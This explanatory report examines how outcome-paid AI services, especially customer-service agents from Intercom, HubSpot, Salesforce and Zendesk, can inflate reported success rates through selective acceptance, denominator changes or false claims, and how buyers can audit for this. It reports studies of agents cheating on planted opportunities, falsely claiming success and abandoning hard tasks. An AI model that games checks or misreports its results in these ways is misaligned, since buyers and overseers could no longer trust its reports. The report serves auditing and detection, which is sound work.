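# Detecting when AI services accept easier cases because success is rewarded

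## How a success rate can rise without better work

Under outcome-based payment, a buyer pays for a service only when it achieves a defined result, such as a job seeker finding work, a patient staying off drugs, or a customer getting an answer to a question. Sellers of artificial intelligence have begun to offer it, and some vendors of customer-service software now charge per resolved conversation. Most AI services still charge by subscription or by the token (the chunk of text that a language model reads or writes). Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) explain in *Teaming Up with AI* that payment by the token rewards wordy answers, while a flat subscription rewards answers that are cheap to produce. Economists usually recommend paying for results to correct such incentives.

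A service that earns money or reputation from its success rate can raise that rate by working better or by turning away work that is likely to fail. The second practice is called selective acceptance, and economists who study hospitals and job training know it as cream-skimming. No published study appears to have documented a deployed, outcome-paid AI service doing this. The existing work consists of theory, experiments on AI models, and a longer record from human services where one party changed the rewards and another kept the data.

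### Two success rates

A case is one unit of work that someone offers to a service, such as a customer conversation, a coding task or a patient. Coverage is the share of offered cases that the service accepts. The reported success rate divides successes by accepted cases. The overall success rate divides the same successes by all the cases offered. Since the number of accepted cases cancels out, it follows that

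overall success rate = coverage × reported success rate.

Intercom's *Fin AI Agent automation rate*, a help page for its customer-service agent Fin, gives the same identity in different terms: automation rate equals involvement rate times resolution rate. An agent that takes part in 50% of eligible conversations and resolves 60% of those has an automation rate of 30%.

Suppose a buyer offers a service 1,000 cases, and the service succeeds in 90% of the 600 easy ones and 40% of the 400 hard ones. If it accepts everything, it gets 540 easy successes and 160 hard ones, 700 in all. Its success rate is then 70% of both the cases it accepted and the cases it was offered.

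If the service accepts all the easy cases but only 100 of the hard ones, it succeeds in 580 of 700 attempts. The reported rate rises to 83%, while coverage falls to 70% and the overall rate to 58%. The quality of the work hasn't changed, since an easy case still has a 90% chance of success and a hard one 40%. The reported rate rises because the case mix (the proportions of easy and hard) among accepted cases shifts from 60% easy to 86% easy. The service also loses 120 successes it would have had on the hard cases it now declines, though some of those cases may succeed elsewhere.

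A buyer can use the identity only if they can count the offered cases. Intercom warns that if its software does not have data on a company's full support volume, involvement can appear to be 100%, and the automation and resolution rates are then equal. In the example, a buyer whose logs begin at acceptance would find 700 cases and 580 successes, and would calculate both rates as 83%.

### Which cases are worth accepting

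A provider is paid a fee *b* for each success and spends *c* on each attempt, whether or not it succeeds. If a case has probability *p* of success, accepting it brings in *pb* on average. A provider that cares only about money therefore accepts the case when *pb* ≥ *c*, or equivalently when *b* ≥ *c*/*p*.

If the provider receives $1 per success and spends $0.50 on each case, it makes an average of $0.40 on an easy case and loses an average of $0.10 on a hard one. Accepting all 1,000 cases yields a profit of $200, accepting the easy ones and 100 hard ones yields $230, and accepting only the easy ones yields $240. Profit is therefore highest when the provider accepts no hard cases, which gives a reported rate of 90%, compared with 83% in the example, and an overall rate of 54%. A real provider might still accept some hard cases because it can't reliably tell them from easy ones in advance,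 or because the buyer would notice if it accepted none.

*Matching Tasks to Agents* (Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2026) calls *c*/*p* the critical value. It studies a slightly different problem, in which a buyer chooses one of several agents for a single task and pays it only on completion. Each agent privately knows its own cost and chance of success. The paper proves that an agent's incentives to report honestly and to make the effort depend on cost and probability only through *c*/*p*, whereas the buyer's profit also depends on *p* itself. For example, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time at a cost of 45 cents and one that succeeds 40% of the time at a cost of 20 cents both need a fee of at least 50 cents. They will take exactly the same contracts, but the first will succeed more than twice as often.

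A fine for failure makes hard cases even less attractive, even if it is meant to encourage better work. *MarketBench* (Fradkin and Krishnan, 2026), a test of whether AI models can bid sensibly for work, uses a break-even price that adds the expected fine to the cost: (*c* + *f*(1 − *p*))/*p*, where *f* is the fine. With a 50-cent fine, the break-even price in the example rises from $0.56 to $0.61 for an easy case and from $1.25 to $2.00 for a hard one.

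A fee that grows with difficulty can remove the incentive to choose easy cases. *Diagon* (2026), a simulated labour market for AI agents, divides each task's reward by the task's success rate, so hard tasks pay more. Suppose the buyer in the example pays 60 cents divided by *p*, which comes to $0.67 for an easy success and $1.50 for a hard one. Either kind of case then brings in 60 cents on average and costs 50 cents, so the provider has no reason to prefer one to the other. The buyer also pays less, $600 for the 700 successes instead of $700. However, this fee requires knowing the difficulty of each case beforehand. *Diagon* uses a fixed pool of 234 benchmark tasks and can measure what a baseline model spends on each. A company that receives new questions from customers every day can't measure their difficulty in advance this way.

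### Ratings and renewals

A public track record can give AI agents a reason to accept jobs selectively, even without a fee per success. Zhang, Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning*, describe agents that accept or reject each job and carry a public history between jobs, with clients offering more to agents with strong histories. A success is then worth its fee plus whatever it adds to later fees, while a failure reduces later fees, so the track record acts like a fee and a fine together. They also point out incentives to accept more work, since more jobs bring more reviews and an agent loses the income from jobs it turns down.

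If a service is judged by its reported success rate, taking another case improves its expected rate only when that case's chance of success is above the current rate. This can rule out cases that would be profitable under a fee per success. For example, a service that earns $1 per success and spends 50 cents per attempt can expect to make 10 cents on a case with a 60% chance of success, whatever its current success rate. But if the service is ranked by that rate, and the rate is currently 85%, it would do better to refuse the case. It would rank highest by taking only a few near-certain cases.

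A renewal clause instead sets a fixed bar, such as renewing the contract only if the reported rate reaches 80%. If the service accepts every easy case, it can take only 150 hard ones (600 expected successes in 750 attempts) and has to turn away the other 250, even if the fee would have made each of them profitable.

### Other ways to get from 70% to 83%

A buyer who sees the reported rate rise from 70% to 83% cannot conclude that the provider has begun to refuse hard cases, because other changes can produce the same figure. The table shows some of them for 1,000 offered cases. The last column applies the original definition of success to the actual outcomes.

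| What changed | Cases in the denominator | Recorded successes | Reported rate | Actual overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1,000 | 700 | 70% | 70% |
| The service refuses 300 hard cases | 700 | 580 | 83% | 58% |
| Better work (95% of easy cases, 65% of hard) | 1,000 | 830 | 83% | 83% |
| Easier inflow (860 easy cases, 140 hard) | 1,000 | 830 | 83% | 83% |
| A looser definition turns 130 failures into successes | 1,000 | 830 | 83% | 70% |
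| A new denominator leaves out 157 failures | 843 | 700 | 83% | 70% |
| The service falsely claims success in 130 failures | 1,000 | 830 | 83% | 70% |

Better work and an easier inflow agree in every column, so the overall rate can't tell them apart either. An inflow can become easier for reasons nobody at the provider controls, for instance a wave of customers who have all forgotten their passwords. (What further records could separate the rows is a matter for the worked audit later on.)

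In the summer of 2026 Fin, a live product, changed the denominator of its resolution rate. It stopped counting conversations in which the agent was active but never had the chance to answer. Fin gives the example of a company with 1,000 conversations in a month. The agent was active in 750, had the chance to answer in 500, and resolved 250. The resolution rate was 250 out of 750, or 33%, under the old definition and is 250 out of 500, or 50%, under the new one. Involvement falls from 75% to 50%, and the automation rate stays at 25%. Fin announced the change openly and describes the new rate as the truer measure of performance. That is reasonable, since an agent can hardly fail at a question it never gets to answer. But a manager who compared an old figure with a new one would see a jump of 17 points even though the agent still resolved 250 conversations. Custom reports built earlier keep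 the old definitions, so two charts at the same company can show different rates.

False claims belong on the list because current AI agents do cut corners. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on difficult assignments, most of which included a planted opportunity to cheat, such as a file with the answer in it. Averaged over ten kinds of task, the cheating score ranged from 11.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9% for Grok 4.7. These scores measure how often an agent tries to use an opportunity planted by researchers, including failed attempts, so they don't estimate the share of false successes in ordinary work. Still, they make it hard to accept an agent's own record of its successes without checking it.

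### What can change after a case is accepted

So far *p* and *c* have been fixed. In practice the provider influences both, because it decides which model answers and how long that model works. The buyer sees neither decision, which creates what economists call moral hazard. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) describes providers' incentive to substitute a cheaper model without telling anyone. It proposes pay for performance as a remedy, since higher pay for good answers can cover the extra cost of a better model. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) analyses a contract that gives the agent a share of the reward, and finds a threshold share at which the agent switches from one model to another.

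This remedy can fail when the client pays per success and leaves as soon as an attempt succeeds, as one might when trying to get a single theorem proved. *Anytime Contracts for AI Services* (Velasevic, Saig and Mazumdar, 2026) analyses this case. The provider collects exactly one fee whichever model it runs. If each attempt costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*, the provider needs 1/*p* attempts on average, at a total cost of *c*/*p*. It therefore prefers the model with the lower *c*/*p*, which is the critical value again. The paper illustrates this with two older models from a public leaderboard of coding agents. Claude Opus 4.1 solved 61% of the tasks and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 50%, a ratio of 1.22, but Opus cost about 3.4 times as much, so the provider would prefer Sonnet. Raising the fee does not help, because the provider gets the same fee either way. If the client instead has a steady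 stream of separate cases, each extra success earns another fee, and a high enough fee can favour the stronger model.

Selective acceptance can hide the drop in success rate that a weaker model would otherwise cause. Suppose the provider in the 1,000-case example switches to a model that costs 10 cents per attempt and succeeds in 85% of easy cases and 5% of hard ones. At a fee of $1 per success, hard cases still lose money, so the provider refuses them all. Its profit rises to $450, from $240, the most it could earn with the old model. The reported success rate is 85%, up from the original 70%, although the service is now worse at both kinds of case and the share of all 1,000 cases that succeed has dropped to 51%.

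An agent can also accept a hard case and give up on it early, which leaves coverage unchanged. In *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had one language model play an employee who supervises another model's work. The employee's instructions encouraged continued work in one condition and called for a correct result at low cost in the other. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, the economical instructions cut the agent's token use by more than half and left overall success almost unchanged, at 48.2% compared with 48.8%. However, success rose from 62.2% to 66.7% on easy repairs and fell from 39.8% to 25.0% on hard ones. The pattern did not hold on a set of school mathematics problems, where the hard group did better under the economical instructions. The experiment also does not show that a payment rule would cause this behaviour, since the researchers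 prescribed it in the instructions.

The easiest way to raise a success rate is to claim successes that did not happen. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (Su, 2026) models an agent that reports its own result and receives a bonus based on that report. If nobody checks, any positive bonus makes "success" the best report, whatever the outcome. Su defines the gaming rate as the share of claimed successes that were not successes. In the last row of the table, it is 130 out of 830, or 16%. Su also argues that with independent checks, this rate is at most the product of their miss rates, so two checks that each catch 70% of false claims would keep it to 9% or less.

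That bound holds for undetected false claims as a share of all claims made, including those the checks catch. Their share of the claims that pass the checks can be higher. Suppose an agent claims success in all 400 hard cases of the example, and a check catches 90% of the 240 false claims. The remaining 24 false claims pass along with 160 true ones, so 13% of the claims that pass are false, above the 10% bound. This matters mainly in hard cases, because they supply most of the failures.

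Xu and colleagues pair payment for verified results with a fine on anyone who approves defective work as finished. The fine equals the damage divided by the probability of an audit. If a defective delivery does $2 of harm and auditors check one delivery in ten, the fine is $20. A provider that admits failure pays no fine, so this rule need not discourage providers from taking hard cases the way a fine on every failure does.

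Checking costs money, and noisy checks raise the buyer's expected payment. Saig and colleagues study contracts in which the buyer starts with a crude signal and pays for a better one only when the crude signal warrants it. In one of their experiments, as Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen recount, the best such contract sent short answers to an expensive evaluation and paid 47 cents for the ones that passed. It paid 3 cents for long answers without inspecting them. The buyer was 14% better off than under the best simpler scheme.

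### Who does the selecting

The provider can filter out doubtful cases before they reach its model and send them elsewhere, or the model itself can decline a case or hand it to a person. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen expect the model's incentives to resemble the provider's, either by design or through training, though they concede that this assumption partly conflates the two sets of incentives. Their evidence is thin. They cite a drop in the performance of Claude Code, a programming agent, which the product's creator attributed to changes in how long the model thinks. This example shows a company economising on effort, but not a model responding to the reward for a case.

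Often the buyer does much of the selecting. Fin lists several reasons an agent may get no chance to answer, including the buyer's own escalation rules, workflows that start before the agent can reply, and usage limits. Fin's glossary entry *Involvement Rate* names restrictive routing rules among the most common causes of low involvement, along with limited channels and gaps in the agent's content. If a company tells its agent to pass every billing dispute to staff, and billing disputes are hard, the resolution rate will rise even though the vendor has changed nothing. End users also sort themselves. Some request a human before asking anything, and others type "Hi" and leave.

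Declining a case can be the right decision. In Fradkin and Krishnan's model, agents know whether they can solve a task, and the task goes to the cheapest agent that can. If none can, nobody attempts it. They prove that assigning tasks this way does at least as well as always using a fixed agent or running two agents in parallel, partly because it avoids the cost of attempts that would fail.

The same reasoning applies to the hard cases in the example. Let *v* be the value to the buyer of a success by the service, compared with what would happen to the case otherwise. An attempt costs 50 cents and succeeds 40% of the time, so it is worth making if *v* is at least $1.25. If a member of staff would solve the problem quickly and cheaply anyway, *v* may well be lower, in which case refusing saves money. If *v* is $3, each refusal loses 70 cents of expected value, but a provider paid $1 per success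 will still refuse.

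## Customer-service agents paid per resolved conversation

By the autumn of 2026 at least four large software companies were selling AI agents for customer service at a price per resolved conversation. Intercom charges $0.99 for each success by its agent, Fin. A company that runs Fin on another firm's help desk also pays $49 a month, which covers the first 50 successes. HubSpot used to charge $1.00 for every conversation, according to MarTech's *HubSpot moves to outcome-based pricing for some Breeze AI agents*, but since 14 April 2026 it has charged $0.50 per resolved conversation. Salesforce's Help Agent went on general sale in July, according to CXM's *Salesforce Unveils Help Agent With Outcome-Based Pricing*. It costs $2 per resolution, according to Constellation Research's *Salesforce takes a run at outcome-based Help Agent pricing*.

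Zendesk, which sells help-desk software, includes 5 to 15 resolutions a month per member of support staff, depending on the plan. It does not publish the price of additional resolutions, but *Zendesk pricing and plans*, a guide on another vendor's blog, cites outside estimates of roughly $1.20 to $2.00 each.

### What counts as resolved

Intercom counts a conversation as resolved by Fin when the customer confirms that the answer helped, or leaves without asking for anything more. On outside help desks, 24 hours of silence after Fin's last answer is enough. Silence after a clarifying question doesn't count, because Fin has not yet answered anything. If the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, even in a later billing period, Intercom removes the charge. But the buyer still pays 99 cents if a frustrated customer reads the answer and leaves. For phone calls, Intercom's *Understanding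 Fin outcomes* requires only that the caller ask a question and receive at least one answer before the call ends.

HubSpot counts a conversation as resolved only if the agent shares a content source, such as a help article, or performs an action, such as a password reset, and 72 hours then pass without a "qualifying handoff", as HubSpot's *Understand the customer agent* calls it. Only the visitor can cause a qualifying handoff, by asking for a human or by triggering a phrase or guideline that the buyer has configured. If a manager or a workflow reassigns the conversation to an employee, it can still count as resolved. The status is final after the 72 hours, even if the visitor complains later.

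At Zendesk, once a conversation has been silent for 72 hours, a language model reads the text and judges whether the agent met the customer's request. If the conversation passes, Zendesk calls it a verified resolution and deducts it from the buyer's allowance. If it fails, Zendesk calls it a contained resolution and doesn't charge for it. If a member of staff had to finish the job, Zendesk calls it an assisted escalation, which is also free. Zendesk's press release describes the check as independent. The checking model may well be separate from the agent, but it belongs to Zendesk, which also bills the buyer.

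Salesforce charges when Help Agent resolves an issue on its own from start to finish. It doesn't charge if the customer gives negative feedback, asks for a human or is escalated to the service desk, according to Mansfield, writing for the consultancy UpperEdge. CXM reports that there is also no charge when a customer abandons the chat unsatisfied. That customer can be hard to tell apart from one who left satisfied, since both stop typing. CX Network's *Salesforce launches pay-per-resolution agent* quotes Bill Staikos, an adviser, who asks who defines "resolved" when a customer gives up or reopens the issue.

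Intercom criticizes its competitors in Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, warning that most vendors use their own AI to grade their work, which creates a conflict of interest when the grade also determines the bill. It advises buyers to ask how many resolved conversations the same customer reopens within 24 or 48 hours. This sound advice also applies to Fin. My AskAI's *Intercom Fin AI Pricing Explained*, a competitor's guide, points out that Intercom's own model decides which conversations count as resolved.

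### From arrival to invoice

Suppose a customer writes to an online shop because it charged her twice for a parcel that never came. This is a hard case, and at several points it can be left out of the count or counted wrongly.

| Stage | What can happen to the hard case | Who sets the rule | Effect on the reported rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | A workflow sends it straight to staff, or the agent doesn't serve that channel | Buyer | Leaves the denominator |
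| Before the first answer | An escalation rule or a usage limit stops the agent from replying | Buyer | Leaves Fin's denominator since July 2026 |
| The attempt | The agent fails and hands the customer over | Vendor's defaults, plus the buyer's rules | Normally stays in as a failure |
| The wait | The customer gives up without a word | Vendor | Can count as a success |
| The review (Zendesk) | The checking model finds the request unmet | Vendor | Counts as a success since May 2026, but costs nothing |

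HubSpot lets buyers filter incoming conversations by criteria such as customer tier or issue type, so the shop could keep every payment dispute away from the agent. A coverage rate would reveal this only if its denominator included those disputes. Fin defines its coverage measure, involvement, as a share of all new incoming conversations, but its glossary also says that conversations routed away before the agent can engage are excluded. If they are excluded, the shop could send 300 of every 1,000 conversations straight to staff and still see coverage of 100%. Logs that begin only when the agent accepts a conversation would give the same result.

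Usage limits, by contrast, turn away easy and hard cases alike. When a HubSpot customer runs out of credits, the agent stops taking new conversations until the next reset date or until the customer buys more. Fin lets buyers set a hard limit, and Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, which covers the rules before May 2026, describes an option to pause the agent. Such limits change the mix of cases only if conversations that arrive late in the billing period differ from earlier ones, as they might for a company that sends its own bills at the end of the month.

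The agent has some influence during the attempt. When HubSpot's agent doesn't know the answer, it asks the visitor to rephrase or transfers the conversation. Under the rule on qualifying handoffs, a transfer that the agent starts would not by itself prevent a resolution, so the conversation might count as a success if the agent had already shared an article. Fin escalates by default when a customer shows frustration, and no fee is charged for that escalation.

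Help from staff can also turn a failure into a success. With a feature called Human in the Loop, a teammate can approve Fin's draft or supply the answer, and Intercom counts the result as Fin's resolution as long as Fin sends the reply. If the teammate presses "Take over from Fin" instead, Intercom counts the conversation as an escalation. A company that starts using this feature for payment disputes could see its resolution rate rise because its staff are answering the difficult questions.

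The buyer sets most of these rules and can also have reasons to use them in ways that lower the reported rate. Since a failed attempt costs no fee, the buyer has a reason to try the agent on the hardest cases first and leave the failures to staff. It has less reason to pay the agent's fee for the easiest cases. At a wage of $30 an hour, 99 cents pays for about two minutes of a person's time, so a question that takes 30 seconds is cheaper to answer by hand. Salesforce also still sells its agents per conversation, per action and per user. A buyer able to run two plans at once could send likely successes to the agent it pays for per user and likely failures to the one it pays for per resolution.

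A vendor in that position would see its success rate fall through no fault of its own, and might start filtering cases too. An outsider looking only at coverage could not tell which party began filtering first.

### Fin's change of denominator

In the summer of 2026, Fin began excluding conversations it never had a chance to answer from its resolution rate. In the earlier example, this change raised the rate from 33% (250 of 750 conversations) to 50% (250 of 500). A conversation can be excluded because of escalation rules, workflows, usage limits, a request for a person, or a greeting with no question after it.

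Fin says it removed these conversations because they distorted both the involvement rate and the resolution rate, which made it hard for companies to see what to improve. The new dashboards list them separately with the cause of each, which the old ones could not do. Workspaces created on or after 25 June 2026 started with the new definitions. Existing ones moved between 1 and 8 July, and companies could switch their standard dashboards back to the old figures until 3 August. The definition of a resolution did not change, and Fin says billing didn't either, since it depends on the number of outcomes.

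However, the new rate is more sensitive to the buyer's routing than the old one. Suppose the company in Fin's example adds a rule that escalates another 100 conversations, 10 of which Fin used to resolve. Fin now resolves 240. The new rate rises from 50% to 60% (240 out of 400), while the old one would have fallen from 33% to 32% (240 out of 750), because the escalated conversations would have stayed in the denominator as failures. The automation rate falls from 25% to 24%.

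Zendesk changed how it calculates its resolution rate in the same season. Until 18 May 2026, it divided verified resolutions by all the conversations its AI agents had handled, including those that ended with staff. It now also counts contained resolutions in the numerator and keeps the same denominator (*Announcing changes to AI agent reporting*, 2026). If 450 of 1,000 conversations are verified and 150 contained, the rate goes from 45% to 60%, but the buyer still pays only for the 450. Zendesk told its customers to expect the increase and recalculated up to two years of history, so its own charts should show no jump. Figures that customers copied into their own reports before the change still use the old formula.

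### Comparing two months

Suppose the company in Fin's example reads its old resolution rate for June and its new one for July, and that the two months happen to be identical, each with 1,000 conversations and 250 resolutions. The usual way to ask whether two rates differ by more than chance is a two-proportion test. Call the rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the numbers of conversations behind them *n*₁ and *n*₂, and the success rate of both months pooled together *p̄*. The test statistic is

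*z* = (*p*₂ − *p*₁) / √[*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)].

The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance would produce if both months had the same underlying rate. *p̄* is 500 out of 1,250, or 40%, so the standard error is √(0.4 × 0.6 × (1/750 + 1/500)), or 2.8 percentage points. The observed gap is 16.7 points, so *z* is about 5.9. Chance would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about four times in a billion.

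The test shows a large change even though nothing about the work has changed. The arithmetic is right, but the test only rules out chance as an explanation for the gap between the two fractions. It doesn't show why they differ. A manager who had signed a new contract on 1 July could easily take *z* = 5.9 as proof that the contract worked, or that the vendor had begun to avoid hard cases.

The buyer can run the same test on the automation rate and coverage. The automation rate is 250 out of 1,000 in both months, so *z* is zero. Coverage falls from 750 to 500 out of 1,000, and *z* is about 11.5. The unchanged automation rate rules out better work, which would have raised it. Selective acceptance is still possible, because an agent that began refusing 250 cases it had never been able to resolve would produce the same numbers. To distinguish selective acceptance from relabelling, the buyer has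 to read those 250 conversations and check whether the agent's behaviour changed or only the label did.

Even as a guard against chance, the test overstates the significance of the result. It treats conversations as independent, but one broken payment page can lead 200 customers to ask the same question, which the agent either can or can't resolve. If conversations come in groups of 20 and the outcomes within a group have a correlation of 0.05, the variance nearly doubles (1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95) and *z* falls from 5.9 to 4.2. The artefact here is large enough to remain significant, but a modest real effect could lose significance.

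### Following the rate over time

Two months of data also can't show whether the rate was already changing. Intercom's *From resolutions to outcomes* (2026) puts Fin's average resolution rate at 67% and shows it rising by 1% every month. If that means one percentage point, the average for any six months will be six points higher than for the previous six, even if the contract hasn't changed.

An interrupted time series deals with this by estimating the earlier trend and asking whether the series departs from it at a known date. The standard model is

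*Y*ₜ = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*D*ₜ + β₃(*t* − *T*)*D*ₜ + εₜ.

*Y*ₜ is the rate in week *t*, and *T* is the week of the change. *D*ₜ is 0 before that week and 1 from then on. β₀ is the starting level, and β₁ is the weekly trend before the change. β₂ is the sudden shift in level at the change, and β₃ is the difference between the new trend and the old one. εₜ is the effect of everything else on the rate in week *t*. After *k* weeks, the estimated effect of the change is β₂ + β₃*k*. Both terms are needed because a vendor could switch on a filter overnight, which would appear in β₂, or tighten one gradually, which would appear in β₃.

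HubSpot's price change of April 2026 would suit this method well because the reward changed on a known date. Before 14 April, HubSpot earned $1.00 per conversation whether or not the agent resolved it. Now it earns 50 cents if the agent resolves the conversation and nothing otherwise. If an attempt costs the company 10 cents (an invented figure), a case with less than a 20% chance of success used to make a 90-cent profit and now makes a loss on average. According to MarTech, HubSpot's agent resolves 65% of conversations, so average revenue per conversation has dropped to about a third of what it was. A buyer with weekly counts could fit the model to coverage and the overall success rate. Selective acceptance would appear as a drop in coverage without a matching gain in the overall success rate.

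Fin has charged for successes since its launch in 2023, so it offers no such break. Its metric change would also distort this model's results, because the regression would show a jump of about 17 points in the first week of July and attribute it to whatever else happened then. The definitions therefore have to be the same throughout. They can be, because Fin's custom reports can still use the old metrics, which have a full history, and the new ones go back to 1 October 2025. A buyer can calculate both rates for the same nine months before the rollout and compare them.

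Successive weeks also resemble each other. A help article that goes out of date in March causes wrong answers until someone fixes it in May, so one bad week tends to follow another. This autocorrelation means the series contains less information than its length suggests. If each week's error has a correlation of 0.5 with the previous week's, the average of 24 weeks is only about as precise as the average of 8 independent ones. Ordinary regression ignores this and, in that example, understates the standard error of the average by a factor of about 1.7. A result that looks significant at *z* = 2.5 would fall to about 1.4 once corrected. Analysts either model the correlation directly or use standard errors that allow for it, commonly with the Newey–West method, but both approaches work poorly on short series.

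Seasonality causes a similar problem on a longer cycle. A shop gets questions about late parcels in December and about refunds in January, and an agent may be much better at the first kind. If a contract starts on 1 January, the effect of this shift would look like an effect of the contract. Adding a term for each month of the year corrects for this only if the data cover the same months at least twice, preferably more often. Fin's nine months under the new definition don't cover even one full year before the rollout.

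### When a model upgrade arrives with the contract

More data does not help if the vendor changes the model at the same time as the contract. In an account of its work with Zendesk, OpenAI reports that Zendesk can evaluate, test and deploy a new model in under 24 hours, so an upgrade and a new contract can easily fall in the same week. The regression would then need one step term for the contract and another for the upgrade, but both would be 0 in every earlier week and 1 in every later one. Because the terms are identical, no regression can divide the jump between them. If the upgrade comes two weeks after the contract, the two step terms can in principle be separated, but the division rests on just two weekly observations.

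The two effects can also cancel each other out in the coverage figure. If a better model lets the agent take on an extra 5% of conversations, and the new contract leads the vendor to filter out a different, harder 5%, coverage stays the same and the reported resolution rate rises, so the change looks to the buyer like pure improvement.

Such coincidences between a pricing change and a product improvement are probably not rare. HubSpot says that most AI tools don't have outcome-based prices because their vendors can't promise consistent results. A vendor that believes this will switch to payment by results when its product is good enough, so the same improvement affects both the timing of the contract and the success rate. Intercom also connects its new pricing to Fin's growing ability to handle complicated requests.

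A difference-in-differences comparison can separate the effect of the new contract from the effect of the model upgrade. It requires a group of customers who received the new model but kept the old contract. The change in their rates estimates the effect of the upgrade, and subtracting it from the change among customers with the new contract estimates the effect of the contract. Salesforce customers on older plans could serve as this group if those plans run on the same models, but companies choose their own plans, and those that prefer to pay per resolution may have harder cases to begin with. The buyer would also need a record of when model versions changed. OpenAI writes that Zendesk documents each of its model decisions, so at least one vendor has the dates.

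### When a handoff earns a fee

On 12 March 2026, Intercom switched from billing Fin's customers for "resolutions" to billing them for "outcomes", which include some handoffs to staff. Intercom gives this date in its own notice and says that the affected customers received emails about the change in February, although secondhand accounts have put it in late 2025.

The paid handoffs come from Procedures, which are multi-step instructions that a company writes for requests such as a subscription change or a disputed transaction. A company can now have a Procedure end with Fin passing the customer to a person, and it pays if Fin carries out the Procedure up to that point. Intercom argues that this saves staff time even though a person makes the final decision, because Fin has already gathered the context and taken the necessary actions. Handoffs remain free if they follow from a general escalation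 rule, a failed Procedure or a customer's request for a human. The price of a handoff can therefore depend on where the company wrote the instruction. If the instruction is "Send disputes over $500 to the billing team", the handoff is free under a rule for the whole workspace but costs 99 cents under guidance inside a Procedure.

If Fin could settle a disputed transaction alone 40% of the time, Intercom would have earned an average of 40 cents per attempt before March and nothing for a handoff to staff. Intercom would now earn an average of 94 cents from a Procedure that ends in a handoff and runs to completion 95% of the time, more than twice what it would earn if Fin tried to settle the dispute. The buyer, who pays for both the handoff and the staff member, might prefer that Fin try.

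However, the buyer writes the Procedure, so Intercom can't choose the handoff on its own. It could influence the handoff only through templates and advice, or through how readily Fin starts a Procedure instead of giving an ordinary answer. The new fee may also reduce selective acceptance. A vendor paid only for full resolutions has little reason to take a case that a person must finish, but Intercom can now earn 99 cents for doing the preparatory part.

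The standard dashboard would not show a shift toward paid handoffs, because Fin's automation rate excludes them. A buyer with 250 resolutions in a month and a 25% automation rate pays $247.50 before other charges. If 100 free escalations become Procedure handoffs, the bill rises to $346.50 and the automation rate stays the same. If 50 resolutions become handoffs instead, the bill stays at $247.50 and the automation rate falls to 20%.

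To measure the effect, a buyer would need records of all conversations for several months before and after 12 March, including those that never reached Fin. Each record should give the topic, the model version, the Procedure that ran and its wording at the time, how the conversation ended and what it cost. It should also show how long staff spent on the case afterwards and whether the customer came back. Companies that don't use Procedures or the related Tasks are a natural comparison group, since Intercom calls the change "purely cosmetic" for them.

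The fee and the choice of how a Procedure ends were introduced at the same time, so more handoffs after March could just mean that buyers liked having the choice. The clearest evidence would come from Procedures that contained a handoff before March and that the buyer has not changed since. If Fin began to start or complete those Procedures more often, for the same kinds of question and with the same model, the buyer's settings could not be the cause.

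### The public record

No public evidence appears to show that any of these vendors, or their agents, accept easier cases because of how they charge. The vendors mostly publish averages, which can't settle the question. Salesforce says that its agent has handled 4.3 million inquiries on the company's own help site and resolved 70% of them, but these figures don't show which inquiries reached the agent. Fin's undated guide gives an average resolution rate of 76%, up from 67% in March 2026, but doesn't specify the denominator for the new figure, so some or all of the gain could come from a change in definition. The guide also describes the improvement since launch, from 23% to 76%, as about 11% a month. At that pace, it would have taken less than a year, but Fin has been on sale since 2023.

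One published figure does leave little room for selecting easier cases. Fin reports that its agent takes part in 99% of conversations at Lightspeed, one of its customers, and resolves 65% to 72%. If the 99% is a share of all Lightspeed's conversations, few hard cases can have been kept from the agent. But Lightspeed is only one customer, and Fin chose it for its own marketing.

The complaints that do exist are about failures being counted as successes after the conversation, rather than about which cases the agent accepts. On Intercom's community forum, bosbeest objects in *Fin's flawed resolution assumption* that Fin counts a conversation as a success even when a member of staff has had to write to the customer afterwards. Intercom replied that a conversation counts as a resolution if the customer gets an answer and doesn't ask for further help. It also corrected a statement made at one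 of its own events that a teammate's reply would prevent the charge. A buyer can investigate this kind of miscounting by reading transcripts.

Refused cases are harder to find from an invoice. Since 4 March 2026, Zendesk has let its customers list the resolutions behind their usage, with the date and type of each. The list helps buyers check what they paid for, but it can't show cases the agent never took.

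## Language models that may decline a task

A language model can also decline tasks itself if the company that runs it allows this. To raise its success rate by declining, the model has to predict which tasks it would fail and act on that prediction when success is rewarded. Researchers have studied both abilities, mostly with programming tasks and exam questions.

### Nine contracts at a dollar each

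In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered language models a series of small programming contracts. A model gained $1 if its Python code passed every test and lost $1 if it failed any. Declining cost nothing. For each contract, the model estimated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code in a single attempt and learned the result. Earlier offers, decisions and results stayed in the conversation, so by the ninth contract a model could draw on up to eight past results.

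The tasks came from BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python problems. The researchers selected 271 that every model in the original group solved and 193 that they all failed. They built one sequence for each possible pattern of solvable and unsolvable tasks across nine positions, which gives 2⁹ = 512 sequences. Across these sequences, exactly half the tasks at every position are solvable, and the earlier tasks give no clue about whether the next one is. A model that accepts everything or declines everything breaks even on average. A model with perfect knowledge of its abilities would accept half the contracts and earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

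The paper contrasts two models in detail.

| From the first contract to the ninth | GPT-4.1 | Claude Sonnet 3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of contracts accepted | Almost no change | Falls to about 50% by the fifth contract |
| Average predicted chance of success | Almost no change, well above 50% | Falls somewhat, still well above 50% |
| Ability to rank tasks (AUROC, explained below) | Improves slightly | Does not improve |
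| Profit per offer | Stays near zero | Rises |

Claude Sonnet 3.5 made more money because it accepted fewer contracts, not because it got better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. The same was true of the other models whose profits rose sharply, mainly the rest of the Sonnet family and GPT-4.5. Every model stayed overconfident, even after failing half the tasks it had tried.

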